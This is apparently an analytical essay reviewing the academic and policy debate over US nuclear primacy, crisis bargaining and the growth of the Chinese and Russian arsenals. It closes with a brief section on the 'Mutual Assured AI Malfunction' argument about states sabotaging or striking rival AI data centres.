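In the letters that Lantis and colleagues published, Tom Sauer, a political scientist at the University of Antwerp, argued that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough to deter an attack, because he could hardly imagine a dispute for which Washington would accept the certain loss of a major city. Wirtz thought even a remote possibility of retaliation would deter all but the most reckless leaders.

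Sauer's standard, that a single invulnerable weapon rules out a disarming strike, is harder to meet than it sounds. China's roughly 18 long-range missiles did not clearly meet it in 2006, because they sat in fixed silos. Such a force does meet Wirtz's standard, because no attacker could be certain of destroying every missile.

Sauer also quoted Henry Kissinger's 1974 question, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" But Kissinger was talking about the American and Soviet arsenals, which each had thousands of warheads. In 1971, he had said that the United States had some ability to disarm China.

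Blair and Chen argue that a country's first few nuclear weapons add far more to its security than later ones. They point out that the United States goes to extraordinary lengths to stop its enemies from acquiring even one bomb. It would have less reason to do so if it expected to destroy small arsenals easily.

Casualty estimates support the same conclusion. Wirtz cites a calculation that 100 one-megaton warheads, aimed to kill as many Americans as possible, would promptly kill 25 to 66 million. That averages 250,000 to 660,000 deaths per warhead, and the first few would kill more because they would hit the largest cities.

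### Leaders who gambled with their cities

Lieber and Press replied that governments have often risked much more than one city. Germany invaded France in 1914 and lost more than two million people. Britain and Russia could have stayed out of that war but chose to fight. Germany attacked the Soviet Union in 1941, and Japan attacked the United States, which then firebombed more than sixty Japanese cities.

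Most of these leaders did not expect the losses they suffered. German commanders in 1914 planned to defeat France in about six weeks. In 1941 Hitler expected the Soviet Union to collapse within months, and Japanese leaders hoped that early victories would persuade Washington to negotiate. The worst bombing of German and Japanese cities came years later. A president considering a first strike would know that retaliation could arrive the same day.

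Britain fits Lieber and Press's argument better. In the late 1930s British officials expected German bombing to kill hundreds of thousands of people within weeks, far more than it killed in the whole war. Britain still declared war in 1939 and refused to make peace in 1940, because its leaders thought German domination of Europe would be worse.

In their review, *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, Campbell Craig and S.M. Amadae also object that Britain could not have recovered from a general nuclear war, whereas West Germany and Japan were prospering not long after 1945. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told President Eisenhower that eight bombs would put an end to his country. This is a good reason to treat an all-out nuclear war differently from earlier wars, but a weaker answer to Lieber and Press, who asked what a president would do if he expected to lose one or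 two cities, or none.

Lieber and Press's evidence from the 1950s is more relevant to how much retaliation deters. Washington then planned to launch a massive nuclear strike if a Soviet invasion of Europe seemed imminent. By their account, American leaders thought they could probably avoid retaliation against the United States but were never certain, and they changed the plans only when they concluded that surviving Soviet weapons would destroy several American cities.

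Those plans suggest that some officials would have risked losing a city to save Western Europe. But approving a plan is easier than carrying it out, and the plans were partly meant to prevent an invasion. When Eisenhower considered using nuclear weapons against China in real crises, he decided against it, even though China had none.

Wirtz may disagree with Lieber and Press less than it seems, because they have different situations in mind. Suppose an enemy has 20 missiles, and a first strike has a 90 percent chance of destroying them all and a 10 percent chance of leaving three. If each missile that gets through kills 500,000 Americans, striking first leads to 150,000 American deaths on average. If the United States waits and the enemy fires all 20, 10 million Americans die. Counting only American deaths, striking first looks better once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds 1.5 percent.

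In calm times the chance is far lower than that, so Wirtz is right that nobody would strike. During a war over Taiwan, a president's advisers might put it much higher. But they could not know either probability nearly this precisely, and the calculation leaves out everyone the strike would kill abroad. A president could also make an enemy attack less likely in other ways, such as halting the conventional bombing that was frightening the enemy.

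Moral restraint might stop a president from striking first, however little retaliation was expected. Sauer recalled that when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked about nuclear options for the 1991 Gulf War, General Colin Powell refused even to consider them. Lieber and Press answered that research shows the nuclear taboo restrains American leaders but doesn't show how strongly. They added that frightened governments break taboos, as the United States did when it tortured prisoners after the attacks of September 2001.

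### Berlin, Cuba and the failures of pressure

Jeffrey Lantis asked what the United States had gained from its superiority. It already had primacy over almost every country in the world, but it could not stop Iran and North Korea from pursuing nuclear programmes, or slow China's military modernization or Vladimir Putin's turn towards authoritarian rule. Shortly before the American invasion of 2003, Saddam Hussein was still "very confident" that the United States would not dare to attack Iraq.

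These cases show that primacy does not give Washington influence over everything it cares about. They are weaker evidence about nuclear threats, which played little part in most of them. Saddam, for example, wrongly doubted a threat of conventional invasion. Lieber and Press replied that most of Lantis's examples concerned secondary American interests, and that primacy was most likely to help in crises over vital ones.

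Lieber and Press gave Berlin and Cuba as examples. In their account, American leaders felt reassured by the nuclear balance and forced the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to back down repeatedly over Berlin between 1958 and 1961 and to withdraw his missiles from Cuba in 1962. They also think Khrushchev sent the missiles to Cuba to escape American superiority, which would mean that superiority helped cause the crisis as well as helping the United States win it.

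Craig and Amadae read the same history differently. They write that the United States made major concessions in both crises to avoid war, despite its massive nuclear superiority. Over Cuba, Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The table compares Lieber and Press's reading with two others. One is from the International Crisis Behavior project, an academic database that records who won each crisis. The other is from Downes and Glaser's *Compelling with the Bomb?* (2024), which covers only crises in which one country used a nuclear threat to make another change its behaviour (nuclear compellence).

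| Crisis | Lieber and Press | International Crisis Behavior project | Downes and Glaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1958 | American success | No winner | Soviet threat failed |
| Berlin, 1961 | American success | Soviet victory | Soviet threat failed |
| Cuba, 1962 | American success | American victory | American threat succeeded, though both sides gained something |

Western troops stayed in Berlin despite Moscow's demand that they leave. That was a success for deterrence, since the United States only had to preserve the existing situation. But the Soviet side also got something it badly wanted, because the Berlin Wall, built in 1961, stopped the flow of refugees from East Germany.

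The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence for Lieber and Press because Washington made Moscow withdraw missiles it had already deployed. But the United States also had much stronger conventional forces nearby, so it is hard to say how much nuclear superiority contributed.

### Counting crises and threats

Two statistical studies in the same January 2013 journal issue examined the question using more cases. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to win crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, found that nuclear weapons gave states no advantage in compellence.

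Matthew Kroenig's theory applies even when both sides can retaliate. Neither government can credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy its own country, but each can let the risk of war grow until the other gives in. Suppose each side values winning as highly as one city. A side that would lose 20 cities in a nuclear war should tolerate a risk of up to 5 percent, while a side that would lose 50 should give in once the risk passes 2 percent. The stronger side's advantage disappears if the weaker side cares enough about winning. If the weaker side values winning as highly as three cities, it should tolerate a risk of up to 6 percent, which is more than the stronger side should.

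Kroenig examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. In his reply to Sechser and Fuhrmann, he reports that states with nuclear superiority achieved their basic goals 53 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for their opponents. At least one superior state succeeded in 11 of the 20 crises, and at least one inferior state succeeded in four.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time and other states more than 30 percent. They explain that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and that using them would provoke an enormous international backlash. A state making a compellent threat also usually wants something it has long lived without. Pakistan wants all of Kashmir but does not need it to survive, so India has reason to doubt a threat to destroy New Delhi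 over it.

They also argued that Kroenig's evidence supported their own view, because the superior side won only ten of his 20 crises, no better than chance. But half is the wrong benchmark, because many crises end without a winner, as eight of these did in the table they published. The inferior side won three, including the Suez crisis of 1956, which the United States also won. Ten wins to three is a real difference, though 20 crises is a small sample.

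The connection between the wins and nuclear weapons is less clear. The list includes the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, in which Downes and Glaser found no nuclear threat. It also counts the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 as an American victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that even if American nuclear weapons helped to keep China from attacking Taiwan, they did so by deterrence rather than compellence. Kroenig replied that the line between the two is often blurred. In Cuba, for example, the United States was restoring the status quo if the starting point is before the missiles arrived, but changing it if the starting point is after.

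Kroenig concluded that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data were flawed because, in some of their statistical models, states with weaker conventional forces or no nuclear weapons were more successful at coercion. Another possible explanation is that weak states make threats only when they expect to win, while strong states make harder demands. Kroenig rejected this explanation because Sechser and Fuhrmann had tested for it.

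Downes and Glaser make the more basic complaint that few of the cases in these studies involved a nuclear threat. Only six of the 50 threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data did, and only 17 percent of Kroenig's cases. Downes and Glaser found just ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the one over Cuba, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969.

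Downes and Glaser explain the mixed record by what each side knew beforehand. A government that enters a crisis usually knows its opponent has more nuclear weapons, and if that were enough to make it give in, it would have done so earlier. The governments that enter a crisis anyway tend to be committed, so the nuclear balance no longer predicts who will win. Superiority helps more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan. They kept this explanation in the version of their study published in *Security Studies*.

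The 1969 case is closest to the situation Lieber and Press describe, because China had only a small and vulnerable nuclear force. In June, during a border conflict, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, and China did not give way. In August, Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a strike on the real sites, and China returned to border talks.

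Blair and Chen doubt that American superiority ever gave Washington leverage over China, but they concede that the nuclear imbalance between China and the Soviet Union had destabilizing effects. Still, Moscow obtained only negotiations, a victory that Sechser and Fuhrmann later called "feeble".

More recent work has not produced a consensus. Logan's *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (2022) describes the statistical results as conflicting. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that this is because different crises follow different logics, so the results depend heavily on which crises a scholar includes.

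*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that nuclear superiority helps only a country that is weak in conventional forces, far ahead in nuclear forces, and under pressure from a rival. Such a country often makes nuclear threats only as a last resort. The United States has rarely been in that position, but it might be if it were losing a conventional war over Taiwan.

Lieber and Press imagined the United States using its nuclear superiority early in a war over Taiwan. American officials might privately warn Beijing that any move to ready its nuclear forces could trigger an immediate disarming strike. If the warning worked, China would keep its nuclear weapons out of the war while the United States defended Taiwan with conventional forces. Lieber and Press accepted that this would be very risky. If Chinese leaders believed the warning, they would also have a strong reason to disperse their missiles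 in secret.

### What happened in the 1990s

Blair and Chen reasoned that if Russia had been just as exposed since the early 1990s, the dangers Lieber and Press predicted should already have appeared. Blair and Chen saw no sign that Russia or China had taken destabilizing steps, that a new arms race had begun, or that Washington had contemplated a preventive nuclear strike on either country. They admitted that the period was "not a perfect crucible" but thought most of the evidence counted against the theory.

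The test works only if Russia was that vulnerable, which Blair and Chen themselves doubted. If tens of Russian weapons would have survived a first strike, the United States never had primacy over Russia, and the 1990s are not evidence of what primacy does. Blair and Chen's argument is still a fair challenge to anyone who accepts Lieber and Press's calculation.

No serious crisis in the 1990s tested the effects of Russia's vulnerability. Relations were good enough for Washington to help Russia protect its nuclear weapons, and the Russian government was too short of money for an arms race even if it had wanted one. Lieber and Press's reply to Lantis applies here too, since they expected primacy to matter mainly in crises over vital interests. The 1990s are therefore evidence against the idea that vulnerability is dangerous by itself, but we can learn little from them about its effects during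 a confrontation.

In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a possible submarine-launched missile. This serious false alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin but passed within minutes. Yeltsin had little reason to expect an American attack that day, but in a crisis he might have found the warning easier to believe.

China faced a crisis over Taiwan in 1995–96, when its few long-range missiles were unfuelled and sat in known silos. Downes and Glaser list a Chinese nuclear threat meant to deter the United States, but no American nuclear threat. China made its threat despite being vulnerable, and the United States sent aircraft carriers despite the threat. The war in Ukraine has since brought a more dangerous confrontation with Russia, but by then Russian forces were in better condition than in the 1990s.

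### Damage limitation against China

As China's arsenal grows, the United States is less likely to be able to destroy all of it, so it matters more whether destroying most of it would be worthwhile. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) argued that the United States should stop trying to preserve a damage-limitation capability. They thought this was technologically infeasible and would add nothing to deterrence, while worsening relations with Beijing and making nuclear escalation more likely in a crisis.

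In a policy brief, Glaser wrote that the United States could meet its most important commitments in the region without this capability. He also warned that pursuing it would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized Chinese attack, because China, fearing a first strike, might keep more missiles ready to fire or let more officers launch them.

In a 2017 exchange of letters, Green and Long, who had studied American efforts to find Soviet mobile missiles, disagreed with Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter about damage limitation. They thought it was far more feasible in a long arms race than Glaser and Fetter did, and that it could make a vital contribution to American strategy. One possible contribution, according to Kroenig's theory, is that a president who expects to lose fewer cities can run greater risks to defend an ally.

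Talmadge (2019) explains that the dispute is hard to separate from China's own security, because if China makes its missiles harder to destroy, even purely for defence, it reduces what an American strike could achieve. She adds that Washington's preference for damage limitation does not mean it intends to start a nuclear war.

In 2020 Oriana Skylar Mastro, an American specialist on China, replied to Gomez in *U.S. Nuclear Policy at an Inflection Point*. She wrote that American policy should increase China's confidence in its ability to retaliate, rather than pursue a build-up, so that Beijing would not feel it had to adopt a more dangerous posture. Satellite images revealed China's new silo fields the following year, so there was little time to test whether reassurance would work.

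The table uses Lieber and Press's 2023 figures for China's deliverable warheads: the number at the time, the number they expected within a few years, and the Pentagon's projection for 2035.

| Chinese warheads | Left if a strike destroys 90% | Left if it destroys 95% | Left if it destroys 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 35 | 18 | 4 |
| 700 | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| 1,500 | 150 | 75 | 15 |

If China had 1,500 warheads, a strike that destroyed 90 percent of them would leave 150, more than the 100 in the casualty estimate that Wirtz cites. The death toll might be lower than that estimate because Chinese warheads are generally smaller than the one-megaton weapons it assumes, and some could not reach the United States. But destroying 90 percent of the warheads would not prevent 90 percent of the deaths, because China could aim the remaining warheads at the largest cities. Damage limitation therefore works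 best against a small arsenal or with a nearly perfect strike, and China's build-up makes both less likely.

Defenders of damage limitation can answer that once a nuclear war had begun, saving even a fraction of those people would be worth a great deal. Glaser and Fetter's stronger argument is that the weapons needed to save them could make a nuclear war more likely. By 2025 Glaser thought the prospects for damage limitation against major powers were poor and getting worse.

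Much of the recent argument is about how the United States should respond to China and Russia together. Robert Gallucci, a former American diplomat, debated this with Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi, two former Biden administration officials, in *In Denial?*, a 2025 exchange in *Foreign Affairs*. Narang and Vaddi agreed with him that presidents must consider the risk of an arms race, but they said that China and Russia were the ones drastically expanding their arsenals and that Washington needed a new approach.

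How many more warheads the United States would need depends on their purpose. To retaliate, it needs enough surviving weapons to hit a set of targets that need not grow when China adds missiles. To attack China's silos, it needs at least two more warheads for each new silo, and more to be confident that none survives. Since New START expired, no treaty has limited how many warheads it can deploy.

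## What Washington intended, and how Moscow and Beijing responded

In *Foreign Affairs*, Lieber and Press inferred from the navy's and air force's choice of upgrades that Washington was deliberately seeking primacy. They argued that a country worried mainly about terrorists and small hostile states would not need another thousand submarine warheads able to destroy silos. It would also have little use for a stealth bomber that could fly extremely low, since flying low helps only against air defences as advanced as Russia's or perhaps China's.

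### The dispute over American intentions

The official denial came that autumn in *Nuclear Exchange* (Flory, Payne and colleagues 2006), a debate about the article in the letters pages of *Foreign Affairs*. Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, wrote that the article contained "so many errors, on a topic of such gravity" that the Pentagon had to respond. According to Blair and Chen's summary, he called the charge of a first-strike strategy "an erroneous inference" because the United States was making large cuts in its arsenal and presidents had long said the arsenal was for retaliation.

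Keith Payne, a defence contractor who had held a senior Pentagon post under George W. Bush, cited declassified documents to show that American leaders had given up on winning a nuclear war by the mid-1960s. He added that the United States had retired the MX, its best missile for destroying silos, and had almost no protection against enemy warheads.

Cuts to the US nuclear force are weak evidence that Washington was not planning a first strike, since a smaller force can be better at destroying silos and the air force was moving the MX's warheads to the Minuteman. The lack of defences is stronger evidence, because a government planning to strike first would want shelters and interceptors to protect against the warheads it failed to destroy. In 2006 the United States had no serious shelter programme and only a dozen or so long-range interceptors.

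Lieber and Press answered that the upgrades went far beyond what retaliation required. They also cited declassified war plans from as late as 1969 that included options to strike the Soviet Union first. Planners thought a president might use some of these options in a surprise attack. Lieber and Press expected the files from later decades to contain similar plans.

Blair and Chen thought both sides were confusing planning to fire first with expecting to disarm the enemy. During the Cold War and afterwards, the Pentagon required its commanders to be able to destroy 70 to 90 percent of the targets in each of four categories: nuclear forces, conventional forces, war industry and leadership. Planners aimed for an average of about 80 percent and went to great lengths to achieve it. A former target planner told Blair that in 1991 the war plan still aimed 69 warheads at a single radar at Pushkino,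 north of Moscow, because it was strongly built and defended by interceptors.

Even an attack that destroyed 90 percent of the Soviet ICBM force of 1990 would have left well over 100 missiles, so the plans aimed only to reduce Soviet retaliation. But American forces could not destroy even 70 percent of their targets if they waited for Soviet missiles to land. The plans therefore depended on firing either first or on warning of a Soviet attack, and Blair and Chen say that they included options to fire first until at least the late 1980s. This explains the documents that Lieber and Press found and weakens Flory's claim that American forces existed only to retaliate.

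Blair and Chen concluded that the United States had not consciously sought the ability to disarm Russia, but they thought it could acquire that ability by default. If Russia left its mobile missiles in garrison and its submarines in port, a U.S. force built to destroy 80 percent of its targets could come close to destroying all of them.

Podvig took a similar view on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. He thought Lieber and Press had answered Flory and Payne convincingly, because a capability can exist whether or not anyone intended it. But he considered their claim that the policy was deliberate one of the weakest parts of the original article. In his 2005 book *Nuclear Inertia*, Sauer had already blamed bureaucratic politics for how little American nuclear policy had changed since the Cold War.

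Habit is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the W76 fuze, which the navy wanted in the 1990s, when relations with Russia were good. The admiral in charge had said openly that the existing fuze limited the warhead to softer targets, so the improvement in the navy's ability to destroy silos was deliberate, even if nobody had decided to disarm Russia. Three years after the exchange, Chyba and Crouch (2009) still described it as a matter of debate whether the United States was pursuing primacy or achieving it unintentionally.

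Lieber and Press wrote in 2016 that the denials came mostly from people who worked on arms control, while those who worked on regional war plans saw nothing controversial in the claim. The Pentagon openly ran programmes for "combatting WMD", and Lieber and Press argued that protecting oneself from an enemy's weapons and neutralizing its deterrent were two descriptions of the same behaviour. The argument is persuasive for North Korea and Iran, against which Blair and Chen also thought Washington wanted a first-strike capability. It is less persuasive for Russia, whose arsenal is far larger than any that those programmes were meant to defeat.

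Official guidance has since become more candid about counterforce. In a 2013 report to Congress, the Obama administration said the United States must "maintain significant counterforce capabilities" and rejected a strategy of threatening cities. It also required war plans to comply with the law of armed conflict, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. That gives planners a reason to aim at missiles even if they cannot destroy them all. In 2024 the Biden administration told planners to prepare to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time. Neither administration publicly adopted the goal of disarming Russia or China.

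America's alliances provide another motive. Defense Priorities, a Washington research group that favours a more restrained foreign policy, argues that a threat to use nuclear weapons first to defend Berlin or Istanbul is hard to believe if the United States would lose New York as a result. Washington therefore keeps an arsenal large and accurate enough that an enemy must at least consider a disarming strike possible. If that is right, the Pentagon could truthfully deny planning such a strike while wanting Moscow to worry about one.

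### Alarm in Moscow

Lieber told Notre Dame's student newspaper, The Observer, that he and Press had expected controversy but had not foreseen what kind (*Professor stirs nuclear discussion*). On 28 March 2006 Russia's deputy foreign minister raised their article with the American ambassador, William Burns. Putin's foreign policy adviser did the same two days later. Burns told them that the article reflected only its authors' views and badly misrepresented American policy.

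Embassy Moscow reported in a cable on 31 March that Russian officials accepted the article was not a formal statement of policy. Many still suspected that someone in the US government had sponsored it, or at least that influential Americans agreed with it. Arbatov told American diplomats that its appearance in *Foreign Affairs* made it look like a "semi-official statement". Some in the Kremlin linked it to other recent slights, including an American accusation that Russia had passed military information to Saddam Hussein.

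Yegor Gaidar, the former prime minister who had begun Russia's market reforms, made the complaint in the *Financial Times* on 29 March. He wrote that the article had "an explosive effect", and that even Russian commentators who did not dislike America took it as Washington's official position. He thought it would be hard to find a better way to push Russia and China into cooperating on missiles and nuclear technology.

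Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reports that Gaidar also feared the article would weaken Russia's pro-Western liberals. Sergei Karaganov, a prominent Russian strategist, suspected that the article was a deliberate provocation, perhaps meant to make Russia waste money on weapons or to damage its relations with China by showing Beijing how weak Russia was. Gaidar, by contrast, thought the article would drive the two countries together. Neither had any evidence of official involvement, and Gideon Rose, the managing editor of *Foreign Affairs*, said it was ridiculous to think the article was a deliberate attempt to coerce Russia.

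In a 2016 essay, Lieber and Press replied to critics who thought that discussing American superiority openly did harm. They wrote that Russian and Chinese analysts already watched American forces closely, so silence would mainly leave Americans uninformed. That reply is persuasive about specialists, but Gaidar was worried about Russian politics, and Rose thought the article had caused a stir because it told ordinary Russians what many experts already understood.

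Ivan Safranchuk, who ran the Moscow office of the World Security Institute, tried to explain why Russians had reacted so strongly to a calculation they dismissed. He said they thought the United States did not yet have nuclear primacy, but some feared that it might gain it. Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, called American primacy a fiction that could come true if Russia kept underfunding its defence.

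Safranchuk also thought nuclear weapons had become a matter of status. In the 1990s Russians believed the United States would harm them if they had no nuclear weapons, but by 2006 they believed it "would not care about us at all". An article's claim that these weapons might no longer work therefore called into question Russia's status as well as its safety.

He argued that supporters of arms control should, unusually, encourage Russia to strengthen its forces enough to keep mutual vulnerability in place. He thought it unrealistic to ask Washington to give up primacy out of goodwill, because no democratic government would choose to leave its people open to destruction if it had an alternative.

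Putin was already promising to modernize Russia's nuclear forces. AFP's *Putin Stresses Russias Need For Nuclear Deterrent* (2006) reports that on 30 March he called the deterrent a "fundamental necessity" but spoke of keeping only a minimum number of warheads. In May he told parliament that Russia must buy significantly more modern aircraft, submarines and strategic missiles over the next five years. RIA Novosti's *Russia to modernize strategic nuclear forces in 5 years* (2006) also reports his promise of warheads whose path an enemy could not predict.

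Vitaly Shlykov, a former Soviet military intelligence officer, told The Christian Science Monitor that the article had damaged Putin's prestige and that Putin would now spend whatever modernization required. But according to DefenceTalk's *Russia prioritizes strategic forces on security agenda*, Russia planned to buy only 17 ICBMs in 2007, about twice the rate Arbatov had complained about but little more than half the number he wanted. Putin also said that Russia would stop comparing its totals with its rivals' and concentrate on quality.

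These programmes began before the article was published. The Monitor's Russian sources traced the new missiles to Bush's 2001 decision to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had strictly limited missile defences. The first mobile Topol-Ms were already due to enter service in 2006.

### A quieter response in Beijing

China's main public response came from Shen Dingli, a nuclear specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai. On 29 March 2006 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published his article under a title that translates as "Fantasy in Absolute Nuclear Hegemony". Two days earlier, in the title of an article in a Shanghai paper, he had called the end of MAD an "empty dream". Both titles treat primacy as an illusion, and other Chinese strategists doubted that anyone could use nuclear superiority.

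Chinese officers spoke more frankly that June at a meeting in Beijing, described in CSIS's *Conference on U.S.-China Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2006). Retired commanders of U.S. forces in the Pacific and of the U.S. nuclear arsenal led the American delegation, which included several people who had helped draft the last two reviews of U.S. nuclear policy. A retired lieutenant general led the Chinese side. For the first time in this series of meetings, an officer from China's missile force formally took part.

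The published summary does not mention Lieber and Press, but many of the Chinese participants had the same fear. They worried that the "New Triad", the Bush administration's plan to combine nuclear weapons with missile defences and accurate conventional weapons, might be designed to remove China's ability to retaliate, which would let the United States make nuclear threats in a crisis.

Senior Chinese scientists said they had advised the leadership to "wait and see" before changing the size of the nuclear force in response to American missile defences. Others said China would not fall into the "Star Wars trap" of an expensive arms race. But they also said China would expand its arsenal as far as it needed to keep an effective deterrent, which would allow a much larger buildup than the one then under way.

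### Press's prediction and the arsenals since

In spring 2006, Press predicted that Russia's real response would be restrained and China's much more vigorous. The table compares forces in early 2006 with later counts. The recent warhead figures for Russia and the United States are Federation of American Scientists estimates, and those for China come from the Pentagon's reports on the Chinese military.

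| Force | Early 2006 | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Russian ICBMs | 512 | 327 (2026) |
| Warheads on Russian land- and sea-based missiles | 2,480 | About 1,500 (2025) |
| Warheads on American land- and sea-based missiles | 3,066 | About 1,370 (2025) |
| Chinese nuclear warheads of all kinds | About 200 | Low 600s (end of 2024) |
| Chinese ICBMs | 20 | About 400 (2024) |
| Chinese ICBM launchers, including silos | 20 | About 550 (2024) |

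By these numbers, Press was right. Russia cut the warheads on its missiles by about 40 percent, while China tripled its stockpile and increased its ICBM force about twentyfold. But treaties account for much of Russia's restraint, and they cut American forces by even more.

Russia was also less restrained in the kinds of weapons it built. From 2010 it deployed the Yars, a version of the Topol-M that carries several warheads. In March 2018 Putin presented new weapons that he described as Russia's answer to American missile defence. They included the Sarmat, a very large silo-based ICBM, and the Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres towards its target after an ICBM has carried it to high speed. The Avangard, which entered service in December 2019, closely matches the unpredictable warheads that Putin had promised in 2006.

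Two of the other weapons are nuclear-powered. Burevestnik is a cruise missile, and Poseidon is a torpedo meant to cross an ocean. Russia announced successful tests of both in October 2025, and said that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Both are too slow for a surprise attack on silos, but they could still destroy a city after Russia had absorbed a first strike. Neither travels through space, so American interceptors designed to hit warheads there could not stop them.

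The Sarmat programme has had serious failures, including a September 2024 test that appears to have destroyed the launch silo. Even a reliable Sarmat would do little to protect Russia from a first strike, because it is based in a fixed silo. Russia gains more security from the Yars missiles that can leave their garrisons and from its quieter submarines.

China's nuclear arsenal grew much later than Press's remark might suggest. The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* puts it at roughly 200 to 300 warheads for most of the last three decades, and in 2020 the Pentagon still estimated a stockpile in the low 200s. For about 14 years China mainly made its small force harder to destroy by deploying mobile ICBMs and missile submarines.

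Later events do not fully support either side of the 2006 debate. Lieber and Press expected a rapid Chinese build-up. Blair and Chen said this ignored history, since China had not tried to catch up during the Cold War, and for more than a decade they seemed right. China then began what the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) describes as its most substantial nuclear expansion since it first acquired the weapons.

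China's build-up may have slowed a little. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had produced warheads more slowly than in earlier years but was still on course to have more than 1,000 by 2030. It also judged that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, which have roughly 320 silos. Most of the silos would therefore be empty or have unknown contents.

### Why China's arsenal grew

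Fear of an American first strike is one explanation for China's nuclear buildup. The Arms Control Association notes that China's goal of a "lean and effective" arsenal meant having enough weapons to retaliate even as an enemy got better at destroying them, never a fixed number. On this view, China kept its old policy but the threat grew, so it needed more weapons, roughly as Lieber and Press had predicted.

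Vulnerability to a first strike cannot alone explain why China's stockpile grew so fast after 2020, because by Lieber and Press's account China had already been vulnerable in 2006 and for decades before that. By 2020 China was richer, its relations with Washington were much worse, and a war over Taiwan seemed more likely. Zhao, the Carnegie specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, gives more weight to politics, arguing that Chinese leaders came to think a larger arsenal would make the United States accept China's rise.

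Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, argues that Beijing almost certainly has purposes beyond defensive deterrence, and links the build-up to its ambition to take control of Taiwan. China's DF-26 missiles support part of this argument. They can carry nuclear or conventional warheads about 4,000 kilometres, far enough to reach the American base on Guam but not the American mainland. A country concerned only with retaliating against American cities would not need nuclear warheads for them.

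The silos are consistent with more than one motive. They would force an attacker to use hundreds of warheads, and they would also give China a force it could fire quickly in a war over Taiwan. Lieber and Press warned in 2016 that American leaders would mistake a defensive build-up for aggression if they did not acknowledge their own efforts to neutralize enemy arsenals. But even if China built the silos out of fear, having them could lead it to act more boldly.

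### Missile defence and the end of New START

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and American inspectors had not visited its bases since 2020. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The two governments had made no formal agreement by the time the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump said he wanted experts to work on a new and better treaty instead. Days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Moscow would stay within the old limits as long as Washington did. Neither side can inspect the other's missiles to check compliance, and China has never accepted a limit on its own missiles.

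American missile defence has also changed, though so far its goals have changed more than its hardware. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11. In 2006 a strike that destroyed 90 percent of China's 20 ICBMs would have left two, well within that capacity. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of today's 400 would leave 20, and stopping those would take 80 interceptors even if each missile carried only one warhead and no decoys.

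For two decades Washington said that it built these defences against countries such as North Korea, and that it relied on deterrence against Russia and China. In January 2025 Trump ordered a much larger system, later named Golden Dome, to protect the country from attacks by "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries as well. That May he put its cost at $175 billion and said it would include interceptors in space. Trump's order also called for the system to protect America's own ability to retaliate, so it does not prove that Washington wants primacy. But Payne had cited the absence of defences as evidence of American restraint, an argument that would be much harder to make if the United States built the whole system.

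China and Russia jointly condemned the plan in May 2025 as deeply destabilizing. By then they were cooperating in much the way Gaidar had feared, though for reasons that went far beyond one article. Russia's state nuclear company has supplied highly enriched uranium for a Chinese reactor that the Pentagon believes could produce plutonium for weapons. In October 2019 Putin announced that Russia was helping China build a system to warn of missile attacks. When Lieber and Press argued in 2006 that even an alert would not save China's missiles, they assumed that China had no such system.

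## Could a rival's AI data centres be found and struck?

Nuclear weapons survive an attack because they are hard to find or hard to destroy. The largest AI data centres are not hard to find or destroy, because they stand above ground, use as much electricity as a small city and cannot move. Some American strategists have concluded that if a country tries to build the world's most powerful AI, its data centres will be exposed to attack by rivals.

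### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of this argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect a government to fear for its survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The government would act before the rival succeeded, perhaps by secretly degrading a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or, if that failed, by bombing the data centres. Because every government would expect this, each would have less reason to seek dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

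In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the argument, Delaney notes that an attacker could target the energy infrastructure a training run depends on instead of the computers themselves.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, which relies on the threat of retaliation, but this threat works more like a first strike because the aim is to disable the rival's project before it succeeds. Like nuclear primacy, the proposal therefore depends on the attacker being able to find the target, reach it and destroy enough of it.

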